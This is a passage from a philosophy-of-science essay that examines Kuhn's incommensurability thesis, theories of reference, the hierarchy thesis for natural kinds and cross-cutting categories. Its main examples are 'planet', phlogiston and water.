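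Sankey favours a version of the theory, but he thinks the simple version fails in several ways. One is that pointing at a sample does not settle which kind the speaker means. He borrows an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, in which a visitor to Mars meets a catlike animal and names it a "schmat". The creature belongs to some species, but it is also an animal, a physical object and a schmat of a particular sex and age. The visitor therefore has to add a description, such as that "schmat" is the name of a species.

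It is harder to fix a word's reference by naming when nobody can point at the thing named. A chemist might have introduced "phlogiston" as the name of whatever is responsible for fire. Since fire depends on oxygen, phlogiston theorists would then have been referring to oxygen, which is absurd. And if the original naming fixed a word's reference permanently, that reference could not change. But "electron" once referred to the unit charge of electricity and now refers to a particle.

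Sankey therefore lets descriptions help fix reference and lets later use shift it. These repairs make the theory more believable, but critics can no longer use it to dismiss Kuhn quickly, because they have to check each term to see whether its reference changed.

### What Priestley was talking about

The philosopher Philip Kitcher did this for the vocabulary of phlogiston in 1978. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that a burning candle gives it off into the air, and that the flame dies in a closed jar when the air can hold no more. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, now called mercuric oxide, and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually vigorously. He concluded that the gas was air with little or no phlogiston, which could therefore absorb a lot of it, and called it "dephlogisticated air".

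Priestley was plainly talking about something when he described the gas in his jar as "dephlogisticated air". But on a descriptive theory, the phrase refers to air that has lost its phlogiston, and since there is no phlogiston, it refers to nothing. Kitcher's solution was to let different uses of one expression refer in different ways. "Dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when Priestley used it for the gas he had collected, so he could say true things about it, but it referred to nothing when he used it for air without phlogiston, whatever that might be. As McDowell notes, "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen and sometimes failed to refer. A modern chemist can go through Priestley's writings and say, case by case, what he was referring to and whether he was right.

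Kuhn agreed that historians can identify referents in this way, where the old terms refer at all. But he called this "merely a prerequisite" to interpreting a text, in a reply that McDowell quotes. In his 1983 paper Kuhn objected that Kitcher, like Quine, treats reference as the only aspect of meaning that a translation must preserve.

Kitcher's reading splits "dephlogisticated air" into several terms, but for Priestley it was one expression with one meaning, and his explanation of why a candle burns brightly in it depends on that. He said that the gas had room for phlogiston. If a translator writes "oxygen" for the gas and has no word for phlogiston, readers learn that a candle burns well in oxygen but not why Priestley expected it to.

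Kitcher's argument is stronger on comparison, and Kuhn's is stronger on translation. With Kitcher's method, chemists can check Priestley's reports and credit him with discovering facts about oxygen. But the method does not produce a text that makes Priestley's claims and keeps the connections between them. It also works only in hindsight, for someone who already has the word "oxygen". Priestley could not have used it to compare his theory with that of his French rival Antoine Lavoisier, although both men could talk about the gas from the red powder.

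Phlogiston fits the argument from overlap poorly, however, because if nothing is phlogiston, the kind has no members to share with any modern kind. Kuhn had to locate the conflict in terms other than "phlogiston". He held, as McDowell reports, that adding the old terms to modern chemistry would alter "what it is to be an element". Phlogiston theorists thought that a metal was a compound of its rust and phlogiston, while modern chemists think that the metal is an element and the rust a compound.

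### Whether "water" always referred to H₂O

Putnam supported the causal theory with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, which its inhabitants call "water". This liquid has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, but is indistinguishable from water at ordinary temperatures. Putnam held that visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid. He then imagined both planets in 1750, when nobody could do the analysis. Even then, he thought, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, although speakers on both planets associated the same descriptions with the word.

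Kuhn replied that the visitors would send home a different report, beginning "Back to the drawing board!" A compound with such a formula would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures. If the visitors found one that did, something would be badly wrong with the chemistry that gives "H₂O" its meaning. Kuhn's point about chemistry is reasonable, but it does little to weaken Putnam's argument, which requires only two substances that people at some time could not tell apart. Pyrite, for example, was not gold even when many people mistook it for gold.

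Kuhn's point about 1750 is better. Chemists then distinguished substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous, and counted water as an element that was liquid by nature. In the 1780s they reorganised their kinds so that one substance could exist in all three states. "H₂O" covers ice and steam as well as liquid water, so it does not pick out what a chemist of 1750 called "water". Modern chemists can pick that out, but only by saying "liquid H₂O" or, in Kuhn's more careful version, close-packed particles of H₂O in rapid relative motion.

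If a kind needs two properties to define it, it may just as well need three or four. Kuhn asked whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is really water, and whether H₂O is really water at the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Supporters of the causal theory had hoped to avoid choosing which properties are essential to a kind, but they still had to choose, now in more technical vocabulary. Kuhn believed that Putnam himself had by then given up important parts of the theory.

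All this counts against the claim that an original sample and a chemical formula settle what a word refers to, but it is much weaker evidence of incommensurability. If "water" meant liquid H₂O, everything it applied to was also H₂O, so the old kind falls within the modern one instead of cutting across it. Kuhn's own phrase, "liquid H₂O", then describes the old kind in modern terms. He mentioned that some chemists in 1750 used "water" for liquids in general, as many more had done a few generations earlier. That kind would cut across H₂O, since it would include alcohol and exclude ice, but he drew no conclusion from it. He also conceded in a note that laypeople have always used "water" much as they use "gold".

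Kuhn used "gold" as an example of a kind term for which the causal theory nearly works. Most cultures have a word for it, people have applied the word to much the same samples throughout history, and a single property, the atomic number, is enough to identify them. He thought most scientific terms were different. During a revolution, scientists attach a whole group of related terms to new sets of examples, which he called "redubbing", and the causal theory holds only between revolutions. In a later draft that McDowell quotes, Kuhn wrote that the theory could trace the Earth, the Moon and other individual bodies through the Copernican revolution, "but it could not do the same for the kind planet".

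### Neither descriptions nor causes

McDowell argues that Kuhn held neither the descriptive nor the causal theory of reference, though many philosophers have assumed that he held the descriptive theory and concluded that the causal theory refutes him. Kuhn called the causal analysis "a great advance" and thought that something similar should apply to natural kinds. He also rejected one of the descriptive theory's main devices, David Lewis's method of defining all of a theory's new terms at once by their roles. By this method, phlogiston would be whatever leaves burning bodies, enters the air and fits the rest of the theory's description of it. Kuhn objected that working out what such a term referred to in one passage would not help a reader find its referent in the next.

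On McDowell's reading, the speakers of a lexicon share a way of sorting things into groups and keeping the groups apart. Two people may sort things the same way while relying on quite different features. Kuhn's example of "electric charge" shows why one act of naming is not enough. A teacher can point to the moving needle of a galvanometer and say that electric charge moved it. But gravity or a magnet can move the needle too, and the student must also learn to recognise charge in a thunderstorm. The student needs many examples, some contrasting cases and a few laws, and a revolution can change any of these.

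McDowell infers that nobody can refute incommensurability just by citing the causal theory, because a critic must show, for each term, that scientists did not redub it. His argument seems right, and the passages he collects are hard to reconcile with the usual reading of Kuhn. But Kuhn, as McDowell describes him, concedes much of what the critics wanted. McDowell allows that we can now form a concept with the same extension as the ancient Greek term for planets, and he calls it "a good translation". Given what we now know, though, we cannot go on using the old term with all the expectations that belonged to it. Few of Kuhn's critics would deny this, which gives us a reason to stop believing Ptolemy but hardly limits what anyone can express.

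### Sankey's case that little remains

Sankey accepts that translation fails between some theories. He thinks a translation has to preserve the way speakers fix a term's reference, and a later theory may rule that way out. For example, Priestley could fix the reference of "dephlogisticated air" by pointing to his jar or by describing air without phlogiston, and he thought both picked out the same thing. Modern chemists cannot use the term in both ways, because they think only the pointing succeeds. Sankey finds Kuhn's taxonomic version of incommensurability entirely compatible with this account and with scientific realism, the view that science aims at truths about a world independent of us and has made progress towards them.

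Sankey rejects Kuhn's conclusion that science does not converge on the truth. Kuhn argued that nobody can state Aristotle's claims about motion and our own in one lexicon and then measure which are closer to the truth. Sankey answers that if two theories refer to some of the same things, one may contain more truths about those things, whether or not anyone can translate between them. People can also find out which one does, because a lexicon is a small special vocabulary inside a natural language such as English, and English speakers can use the rest of the language to discuss sentences from both lexicons and call them true or false.

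This reply is convincing, partly because Kuhn's alternative is hard to believe. In his 1990 address, Kuhn said that when a historian restates an old belief for modern readers, the restatement is not a candidate for truth or falsity, although the original was. Yet readers who understand the Ptolemaic claim that all planets circle the Earth can see that it is false.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene and two colleagues objected that Sankey begins by assuming realism, which is the point in dispute. They read Kuhn as a kind of Kantian who holds that scientists know only a world of appearances, partly shaped by their concepts, and never the world in itself. Sankey replies that, on Hoyningen-Huene's account, anomalies arise because the world in itself resists some of the concepts scientists try to impose on it. This resistance is a way of affecting scientists, and if the world in itself can affect them, there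 is no reason why their words should not refer to parts of it. The comparison of Ptolemy with Copernicus does not depend on who wins this dispute, because both sets of astronomers agreed which light was Mars, whatever Mars may be in itself.

Sankey later went further in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, describing the whole subject as dead. He argues that if "incommensurable" means that nobody can compare the content of two theories, there are very few examples or none, because shared reference makes comparison possible. If it means only that one special vocabulary does not translate into another, there may be examples, but "one wonders what all the fuss was about", he writes, because they do not prevent scientists from understanding each other, choosing rationally between theories or making progress.

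Sankey also denies that Kuhn had discovered a phenomenon. Kuhn often told how Aristotle's physics had seemed absurd to him until he suddenly saw what Aristotle's words meant. Sankey points out that people have this experience in ordinary conversation. Incommensurability was Kuhn's explanation of the experience, and one can accept that the experience happens without accepting his explanation.

The dilemma works against anyone who wanted incommensurability to threaten the rationality of science, but people have other reasons to care about exact translation. The Copernican executors whose patron's will requires a medal for every planet have already chosen between the two theories, yet they still need to know which bodies the patron meant. Their kind "planet" shares five bodies with the patron's, which is enough for a disagreement about astronomy but not enough for striking the right set of medals.

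### How untranslatable theories can compete

Early critics thought Kuhn had made it impossible to explain why incommensurable theories are rivals. A theory of the planets and a theory of the nerves also have different vocabularies, but nobody has to choose between them.

Sankey, following a 1971 paper by Michael Martin, notes that two theories can conflict even if the extensions of their terms only partly overlap. Mars is a planet in both the Ptolemaic and the Copernican sense, so the two theories' generalisations about planets cannot both be right. The same is true of the other shared planets except the Moon, which circles the Earth in the Copernican theory too.

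Kuhn had used the same conflict over shared members to argue that one lexicon cannot contain both kinds, so the overlap that makes the theories rivals is also supposed to prevent translation between them.

McDowell uses this to separate incommensurability from the splitting of science into specialties, which he thinks some commentators on Kuhn have confused. Neuroscience and general relativity have different lexicons, but they apply to different things at different scales, and a scientist can accept both. Phlogiston theorists and modern chemists make claims about the same fires, and anyone who accepts one theory has to reject the other.

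Scientists can often test such rivals in words that both sides share. On Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus always stays nearer to us than the Sun, so it should never look nearly full. On Copernicus's, it should look nearly full when it passes behind the Sun. Galileo saw it nearly full in 1610, and both the predictions and the result can be stated without the word "planet". McDowell points out that before Lavoisier had any part in discovering a new gas, he was convinced that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. He could ask which part in terms that a phlogiston theorist would have understood, though he needed new ones for the answer.

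Kuhn agreed that the shared terms are enough for discussing differences and making the comparisons that matter in choosing a theory. In the 1990 address, he said that scientists evaluate changes of belief by holding most of their beliefs fixed and asking whether a proposed change would make them better at solving puzzles. But in his last drafts he still denied that scientists can set two incommensurable theories side by side and choose between them on the evidence, because that would take "simultaneous access to the things being compared" (quoted by McDowell).

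This is hard to reconcile with Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), in which the speakers argue over both systems for four days in everyday Italian. Kuhn could reply that Galileo's readers had learned both lexicons and switched between them as they read. If so, they could still judge which system had the better evidence.

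## Whether scientific kinds must form a hierarchy

Kuhn thought that an astronomer could learn both senses of "planet" but could not keep them in one working vocabulary, because of the no-overlap principle. If scientists regularly use kinds that violate this principle, however, a Ptolemaic astronomer could have added the Copernican word to his existing vocabulary.

According to the hierarchy thesis, the general claim behind the principle, genuine scientific or natural kinds never cross-cut. Any two are either nested or have no members in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists this among the suggested marks of a natural kind. The idea is much older than Kuhn. Aristotelians defined a kind by its genus and what distinguishes it from the rest of that genus, which produces a branching tree. As McDonough notes in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* (2003),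 they dismissed "father" as unscientific because it includes some men and some lower animals but not all of either.

The hierarchy thesis matters for more than translation. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, connects it with the belief that each area of inquiry has one best classification, and with an influential argument that every natural kind has its own essence. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors hoped to use the thesis against words like "grue". He proposed that a natural property applies to everything below a single point on the biologists' taxonomic tree. "Marsupial" and "vertebrate" meet this condition, but "biped" does not.

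### Hacking's reconstruction

In 1993 the philosopher Ian Hacking worked out how Kuhn's argument uses the thesis, relying partly on lectures Kuhn had not published. He started from Kuhn's troublesome remark that scientists work in different worlds after a revolution. On Hacking's reading, "individuals do not change with a change of paradigm", but scientists always work with individuals as members of kinds, and the kinds do change. Mars, the Sun and the Earth did not change during the Copernican revolution, but astronomers afterwards had a different set of planets to explain.

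This is a form of nominalism, the view that only individual things exist independently of us and that people make the kinds by sorting them. Kuhn briefly indicated that he would resist it. But Hacking's account of how kinds fit together does not depend on his view of where they come from.

In his 1990 address, Kuhn had mentioned a further "restriction on hierarchical relations" that could also cause incommensurability, and said that he could not spell it out there. Hacking tried to define the structure exactly. Take a class of kinds, *C*, and the relation "is a kind of", *K*. The relation is transitive, so if spaniels are a kind of dog and dogs are a kind of mammal, then spaniels are a kind of mammal. It is also asymmetric, so mammals are not a kind of dog. *C* and *K* form a taxonomy if they meet two conditions:

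- *C* has a head, which is not a kind of anything else in *C*, and every other member of *C* is a kind of the head.
- Every member of *C* except the head is a kind of some member of *C*.

In Hacking's version of the hierarchy thesis, every scientific kind belongs to exactly one taxonomy. A science may have several taxonomies, such as one for animals and one for plants.

The two conditions do not rule out overlap. Suppose *C* contains "animal", "mammal", "male animal" and "stallion". The other three are kinds of animal, so *C* has a head and counts as a taxonomy, but "mammal" and "male animal" cross-cut. To exclude such cases, Hacking would have to add that two kinds in *C* may share members only if one is a kind of the other. His critics take him to mean this, and his argument depends on it. But the added condition is Kuhn's no-overlap principle, so the formal definition gives the principle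 no independent support.

Hacking then asked what happens when two theories each have a taxonomy. As Khalidi reports, he distinguished three cases:

- The kinds may coincide. A translator can then replace one name with the other, as with *Nebenplanet* and "secondary planet".
- The kinds of one theory may subdivide the lowest kinds of the other. Hacking thought that this prevents translation, because the old kind had no scientific subkinds, and no expression in the new science denotes a kind like that.
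- The kinds may overlap. Hacking thought that this prevents translation too, because the overlapping kinds belong to different taxonomies.

Hacking's verdict on subdivision is hard to accept. In the early twentieth century chemists learned that one element can have several isotopes, which differ in mass, and they now recognise uranium-235 and uranium-238 as kinds of uranium. By Hacking's rule, a chemist today could not translate the word "uranium" in a textbook of 1890, although the modern word "uranium" is plainly a correct translation. The rule assumes that every taxonomy ends in lowest kinds, which scientists presuppose cannot be divided further. According to McDonough, Hacking conceded that he could not make clear, nontrivial sense of this idea. Without it, subdivision does not prevent translation, and the case for untranslatability depends entirely on overlap.

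### Poison and real kinds

Hacking also supplied a counterexample to his own thesis. Poisons include arsenic, a mineral, and hemlock, a vegetable, but many minerals and vegetables are harmless, so "poison" cuts across both kinds. Yet a toxicologist can use "poison" and "vegetable" in the same sentence without confusion, and nobody thinks toxicology is incommensurable with botany.

To save the thesis, Hacking borrowed a distinction from John Stuart Mill. The members of what Mill called a real kind share an inexhaustible number of properties, which people can go on discovering. White things do not form a real kind, because they have nothing in common except their colour. Hacking counted arsenic as a real kind but not poison, because poisons have little in common beyond their power to kill people who swallow them. He therefore restricted the hierarchy thesis to real kinds. On this version, two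 theories are incommensurable when their real kinds cross-cut.

Hacking's idea that poisons have little in common fits Kuhn's view that overlap causes trouble by giving people conflicting expectations. If poisons do have little in common, learning that hemlock is a poison creates few expectations that could conflict with a botanist's. This repairs the hierarchy requirement only if every other harmless overlap also involves a class whose members share as little as Hacking thinks poisons do.

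Hacking looked for further support in the work of Fred Sommers, an American philosopher who thought that the predicates of ordinary language form a hierarchy. Sommers studied what people can sensibly say of a thing, whether or not it is true. Both "tall" and "true" can apply to a story, but only "tall" to a building and only "true" to a theory. The things that can be tall therefore seem to overlap with the things that can be true. Sommers answered that "tall" has one meaning for stories and another for buildings, and that the overlap disappears once we separate the two meanings. The psychologist Frank Keil reported that young children almost never break Sommers's rule, even when they misapply words.

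Khalidi and McDonough reply that the rule is too weak to exclude cross-cutting kinds. "Cows are carnivores," for example, is false but makes sense. We can sensibly apply both "carnivore" and "mammal" to any animal, so the two terms obey Sommers's rule even though they cross-cut.

### Parasites, liquids and metals

Khalidi and McDonough offer many other counterexamples, mostly from ordinary biology and chemistry. The table lists some of their pairs of kinds, with examples of each kind.

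| Pair of kinds | In both | Only in the first | Only in the second | Raised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parasite, insect | flea | tapeworm | fly | Khalidi |
| liquid, mercury | mercury in a thermometer | molten iron | frozen mercury | Khalidi |
| acid, organic compound | acetic acid | hydrochloric acid | methane | Khalidi |
| nitrogen family, metal | bismuth | nitrogen | iron | McDonough |
| strong electrolyte, acid | hydrochloric acid | table salt | acetic acid | McDonough |
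| carnivore, mammal | wolf | shark | cow | McDonough |

(A strong electrolyte is a compound that separates completely into charged particles when it dissolves.)

Khalidi argues that "parasite" is a real kind in Mill's sense, because biologists have discovered things about parasites that were not part of the definition. He quotes a textbook that says some trigger starts the change from the infective stage to the parasitic one, and other triggers start each later stage of development inside the host. This is rather weak evidence, because the statement is very general, and Hacking could say that tapeworms and fleas have little more in common than arsenic and hemlock do.

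The periodic table is a much harder case for him, because philosophers usually treat the chemical elements as the best examples of natural kinds. Chemists divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also into families, which are the columns of the table. Some families fit inside one of the three larger classes. The alkali metals are all metals, and the halogens, such as chlorine and iodine, are typical nonmetals. But the nitrogen family cuts across all three classes, since nitrogen and phosphorus are nonmetals, arsenic and antimony are semimetals, and bismuth is a metal.

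Chemists know a great deal about metals as such, including how they conduct electricity and react with acids. They also know a great deal about the families. McDonough, for example, quotes a textbook that explains the chemistry of the halogens by their strong tendency to take electrons from other elements. If arsenic is a real kind because there is so much to find out about it, then the metals and the nitrogen family are real kinds too.

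The example of liquids is especially awkward for Kuhn. In his own account of "water", the chemists of the 1780s replaced a scheme in which water was a kind of liquid with one in which "liquid" and "water" cross-cut, and their chemistry improved.

McDonough has two other objections to Hacking's repair. One is that nobody can tell whether a kind has an inexhaustible number of properties left to discover. If chemists one day learned everything about strong electrolytes but still relied on the concept in their research, it would be odd to call it unscientific. The other is that Hacking introduced the requirement only to exclude a counterexample, when an account of scientific kinds ought to fit the kinds that scientists use. Khalidi adds that very few scientific categories have no properties beyond those people first used to define them. Even "poison" may be richer than Hacking allowed, since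 toxicologists classify poisons by the organ they damage, their chemical mechanism and their route into the body. Hacking could answer that these are facts about particular sorts of poison, not about poisons in general.

Biological classification still looks like a tree, and Hacking thought this was because "we 'force' our classifications to be hierarchic". Ancestry is a better explanation for species and the larger groups above them. Lines of descent mostly branch and seldom rejoin. If two groups each consist of an ancestor and all its descendants, and they share members, then one ancestor is descended from the other and one group lies inside the other. Groups based on diet, habitat, sex or stage of life have no such structure, and they cut across the tree. Larvae, for example, belong to thousands of species that also have adults. Because the biological hierarchy comes from descent, it gives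 no reason to expect the kinds of chemistry or ecology to form one too.

As a claim about all scientific kinds, then, the hierarchy thesis is false, and restricting it to real kinds does not save it.

### Rivals and neighbours

If cross-cutting kinds are so common, most of them cannot belong to rival theories. Parasitologists and zoologists classify some of the same animals in overlapping ways, but nobody asks them to settle which classification is right. Khalidi explains this by their different interests. Zoologists who use the Linnaean system want to know how organisms are related by descent, while parasitologists want to know how certain organisms live on others now. Classical and relativistic mechanics, by contrast, served roughly the same interests, so physicists had to choose between them.

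The explanation also fits the planets, since Ptolemy and Copernicus both wanted to account for the observed motions of the same lights in the sky.

Khalidi extends this idea to the relation between science and common sense. He draws on the anthropologist Scott Atran, who found that everyday classifications of plants and animals often survive alongside scientific ones. Everyday classifications of disease, by contrast, usually give way to medical ones. Khalidi thinks this is because patients and doctors both want to treat the disease, while a gardener and an evolutionary biologist want different things from a classification of plants.

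The British philosopher John Dupré holds a similar view, which he calls promiscuous realism. He thinks there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds, and that which ones people use depends on their purposes. In his best-known example, botanists long included onions and garlic in the lily family, though no cook would call them lilies, and they exclude the calla lily, which gardeners call a lily. Some of Kuhn's opponents on reference can also hold this view. *Externalism without Essentialism* points out that Putnam cited Dupré's account of biological kinds with approval, so a philosopher can believe that the world helps to fix what "water" refers to without believing that kinds form a tree.

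Khalidi argues in *Natural Kinds* (2023) that kinds can be real even if people's interests decide how they classify things. One interest people have is finding out what groups exist in nature, and they may pick out real groups even if there are far more real groups than anyone could use. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) likewise holds that a classification helps scientists achieve their aims because it captures some aspect of the world, and that different aims require capturing different aspects.

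An appeal to interests cannot justify a classification that fails by its own standards. Khalidi requires a classification's categories to have members and clear criteria of application, and to help people explain and predict. An astrologer whose prediction fails, for example, cannot defend it by claiming to be interested in something else.

Khalidi's account of rivalry is still incomplete, because people with the same interests can use overlapping kinds without conflict. "Salt" and "strong electrolyte" cross-cut, since most but not all salts are strong electrolytes and some strong electrolytes are acids. Chemists use both terms to predict how solutions behave and don't need to choose between them. People with different interests can also disagree. In the 1890s, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's rate of cooling that it was only tens of millions of years old. Many geologists,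 who had come to the question by studying rocks, thought the rocks needed much longer to form. The two sides had different reasons for asking, but they could not both be right. Theories are rivals when they make conflicting claims about the same things. Shared interests only make this likely, because people who want to predict the same events will make predictions about those events.

Khalidi probably did not need to concede to Kuhn that cross-cutting classifications cannot be translated into one another. He says we should no more expect such translation than we should expect to translate genetics into cosmology. No group on the zoologists' tree matches "parasite", but zoologists can say that fleas are parasites in a sentence about insects without changing to another language. They have added an overlapping kind term to their vocabulary, which Kuhn said a speaker could not do.

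### Overlap inside a taxonomy and between taxonomies

McDonough tries to keep part of Kuhn's principle by dividing it into two bans. The ban on internal overlap applies to kinds within one taxonomy so, for example, no dog may also be a cat. The ban on external overlap applies to kinds from different taxonomies, such as the two kinds called "planet". Kuhn never separated the two bans, and it is unclear whether he thought one followed from the other.

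McDonough illustrates the relation between internal and external overlap with two ways of sorting letters. One has the classes {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and the other has {A, B}, {C} and {D}. The example doesn't work, because none of these classes cross-cut. {A} and {B} lie inside {A, B}, and {C} and {D} lie inside {C, D}, so all six would fit on one tree. The example works if the second set is {A}, {B, C} and {D} instead, since {B, C} and {C, D} share C and each also has a letter that the other lacks. Each set has no overlap within it, but adding {B, C} to the first set creates an internal overlap. For someone who accepts the ban on internal overlap, this explains what is wrong with external overlap.

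The examples from chemistry and biology refute the internal ban, so McDonough gives it up. He proposes to keep only the external ban. Under that ban, the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds are still incompatible, but the kinds of chemistry no longer have to form a tree.

The proposal removes the reason for thinking that external overlap prevents translation. If a lexicon may contain overlapping kinds, a Ptolemaic astronomer can add the Copernican "planet" to the old vocabulary. The ban on external overlap then adds nothing to the observation that the two kinds cross-cut. Unless McDonough adds a separate account of rivalry, the ban is also too broad, because the kinds of parasitology and zoology overlap even though the two fields are not rivals.

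McDonough's own account of scientific kinds suggests a better use for the ban. He holds that a kind is scientific because of its role in guiding the research of a group with shared assumptions. Chemists use the concepts of water and coffee, but only the concept of water has this role in chemistry. He also distinguishes between understanding a group's kinds and endorsing them. A historian can fully understand the kinds of phlogiston chemistry without believing in them, and a scientist can work with one theory all day and develop its replacement in the evening. But someone who fully endorses a research programme holds that its kinds give the best current description of its subject. The external ban might then mean that nobody can consistently endorse two rival sets of kinds. This limit on belief is plausible, but it doesn't restrict what people can say. A Ptolemaic astronomer could add a word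 for the Copernican kind, use it to state what Copernicus claimed, and reject the claim.

McDonough has a partial answer to this, because he thinks the problems associated with incommensurability need not come from translation. He compares rival theories to two rummy games, Panguingue and Canasta. In Panguingue, players may collect runs of cards in one suit, and the pack has no eights, nines or tens. An experienced player who takes up Canasta might save cards for a run, which does not count in that game, or throw away a six and a seven, assuming no eight will turn up. A beginner would make neither mistake, although the Panguingue player has most of the skills that Canasta requires. Different scoring rules could cause similar trouble, so differences between kinds are only one source of it.

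This is quite a convincing description of what it is like to read Aristotle after studying Newton. But the Panguingue player can learn the rules of Canasta in an afternoon, and each player's language can express everything in the other's game. McDonough's version of incommensurability explains why people misunderstand an unfamiliar theory, but without the claim that they cannot express it.

### What puts two words in one contrast set

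Kuhn gave a better answer to the counterexamples in "Afterwords", a 1993 reply to Hacking and other critics. He restricted the no-overlap principle to terms in the same contrast set, so "horse" may overlap with "male" but not with "cow".

The restriction follows from his view that people recognise ducks by likeness and not by a definition. Every bird resembles a duck in some way, so people could not tell from likeness alone where to stop using the word. They know where to stop because they have also learned "goose" and "swan". A bird that is a little like a duck but much more like a goose is a goose. Neighbouring kinds can mark the boundary only if there is a gap between them, with few or no creatures that belong equally to both. "Horse" and "male" can overlap because "male" does not help mark the boundary of "horse".

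With this restriction, none of the examples in the table contradicts the principle. People learn "insect" by contrast with "spider", and "parasite" by contrast with animals that live independently. They learn "liquid" with "solid" and "gas", and "metal" with "nonmetal". The two terms in each pair, such as "insect" and "parasite", therefore come from different contrast sets. The restriction comes from Kuhn's reason for adopting the principle, whereas Hacking's appeal to real kinds was an arbitrary way to get rid of counterexamples.

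Harder cases occur within a single contrast set. Students learn "acid" and "base" as opposites, but water acts as a base towards hydrogen chloride and as an acid towards ammonia. Under the definitions that Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry introduced in 1923, an acid gives up a hydrogen ion and a base accepts one, so the same substance can do either, depending on its partner. Kuhn could fairly count this in his favour, since chemists had to redefine the two kinds to make room for substances that belong to both. But the redefined terms contrast and also overlap, and the overlap leads to no conflicting predictions because the definitions are relative to the partner.

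The restriction creates a more serious problem for Kuhn's main example. Ptolemaic students learned "planet" by contrast with "fixed star", while Copernican students learned it by contrast with "star", which now included the Sun. Nobody learned the two senses of "planet" together as alternatives, the way children learn "duck" and "goose". If a contrast set is a group of words that people learn together, the two senses are not in one, and the no-overlap principle does not rule out using both. Kuhn needs some other test that puts the two senses in the same contrast set but keeps "male" and "horse" in different ones.

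He might say that terms contrast when they divide the same larger kind, as "horse" and "cow" both divide "animal". But "male" and "female" also divide "animal". And the two senses of "planet" do not clearly divide the same larger kind, because for Ptolemaic astronomers the Earth was not a heavenly body.

Khalidi's appeal to interests suggests another test, on which terms contrast if they serve the same purpose. The two senses of "planet" did, whereas "male" and "horse" usually do not. The test gives the right answer for "planet", but it would also count "salt" and "strong electrolyte" as contrasting terms, and chemists use both without difficulty.

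The test closest to Kuhn's reasoning is whether the terms create conflicting expectations about the things they both apply to. A flea should have six legs because it is an insect, and it should feed on a host because it is a parasite. Those expectations are compatible, but the two senses of "planet" create incompatible expectations about Mars. This test separates the planet case from all the harmless ones.

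But it does so by looking at beliefs about the planets, which people could change without giving up the word. Martianus Capella, a Latin writer of the fifth century, had Mercury and Venus circling the Sun, and he still counted them among the seven planets. So "planet" in the old sense did not commit every speaker to the view that each planet has its own orbit round the Earth. An astronomer could have kept the old word for the bodies that wander against the stars, dropped the Ptolemaic account of how they move, and added a second word for the bodies that circle the Sun. The old kind would even have remained useful, since navigators who find their position from the sky still need tables for the Sun, the Moon and the bright planets, because these move against the stars and the Earth does not.

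Kuhn could reply that the Ptolemaic word "planet" would no longer be the same kind term. Ptolemaic astronomers expected much more of planets than wandering, and those expectations guided their research. A vocabulary that applies the old word to the same seven bodies without those expectations can include both the old and new words without conflict, but only because it omits part of what the old word conveyed. How kinds are arranged can't settle whether a translation should include that part, because that depends on what translations are for.

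## What a translation would have to preserve

Kuhn thought that translators of science, like translators of poetry, have to lose something and choose what to keep. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* he wrote that they repeatedly meet sentences with several possible renderings, none of them complete, and that in choosing among these "there is no such thing as being merely right or wrong". If so, two people can agree about everything that Ptolemaic astronomers said and did, and still disagree about whether the astronomers' word "planet" can be translated, because they want a translation to keep different things.

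### Defining a kind in the other theory's terms

A very strict standard would let the translator use only the other theory's kind terms, joined by logical words such as "and", "or", "not" and "every". Under this standard, cross-cutting kinds provably have no translation. If a vocabulary sorts each thing in a domain into exactly one class, speakers can use it to define a further kind only if that kind consists of whole classes, and a cross-cutting kind includes only part of at least one class.

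To prove this, take any two things, *a* and *b*, from the same class and imagine exchanging them everywhere. Every class keeps the members it had, because *a* and *b* were already in the same one. The exchange therefore makes no difference to a definition that mentions only the classes, so the definition applies to *a* exactly when it applies to *b*. Any kind that speakers can define must then contain all of each class or none of it. The converse also holds, at least for a finite number of classes, since speakers can define any combination of whole classes by joining their names with "or".

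If even one pair of classes cross-cuts, neither class can be defined in the other's vocabulary, because each contains only part of the other.

Ptolemaic astronomers put the Sun and Mars in one class, so no combination of their kind terms can match the Copernican "planet", which includes Mars but not the Sun. Copernican kind terms can't be combined to match the Ptolemaic "planet" either, because it includes Mars but not the Earth, and Copernicans put those two in one class. Kind terms alone can define only a few collections. The Sun, the Moon, the Earth and the five planets easily visible without a telescope form 256 possible collections, counting the empty one. A vocabulary that only divides these eight bodies into planets and non-planets can define four of them: the planets, the non-planets, all eight bodies, and none.

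The result is secure, but it can't be what Kuhn had in mind, because translation by this standard fails even where nobody sees a problem. Astronomers who have only the undivided word "planet" cannot define Kepler's "primary planet", although his classes fit inside theirs. Zoologists cannot define "parasite" from the names of the main animal groups, since some roundworms are parasites and others live freely in soil. Definition can fail in both directions even when no two kinds cross-cut. Suppose one scheme sorts four letters into {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and another sorts them into {A, B}, {C} and {D}. Neither scheme's classes are enough to define all of the other's, yet for any two of the six classes, either one contains the other or they have no letters in common.

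The proof also depends on leaving out most of the language. If a vocabulary contains "is brighter than", exchanging the Sun and Mars does make a difference, because the Sun is brighter than the Moon and Mars is not. Ptolemaic astronomers had that phrase, along with numbers, words for motions and the names of individual bodies. Kuhn's imaginary translation manual could have used any of them.

### Listing the members

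If the translator may use names, a Copernican can render the Ptolemaic "planet" as "the Copernican planets except the Earth, plus the Sun and the Moon". This picks out the right seven bodies whether or not Copernicans already counted the Moon as a planet. A list of the seven names would also work.

The executors of the patron's will need no more translation than that. The patron wanted a medal of every planet, and in 1500 everyone who knew any astronomy could have named the seven. The executors would have gone wrong only if they failed to notice that the word "planet" had changed its meaning. Once they noticed, they could have looked up the list and struck the right medals without believing any of Ptolemy's astronomy.

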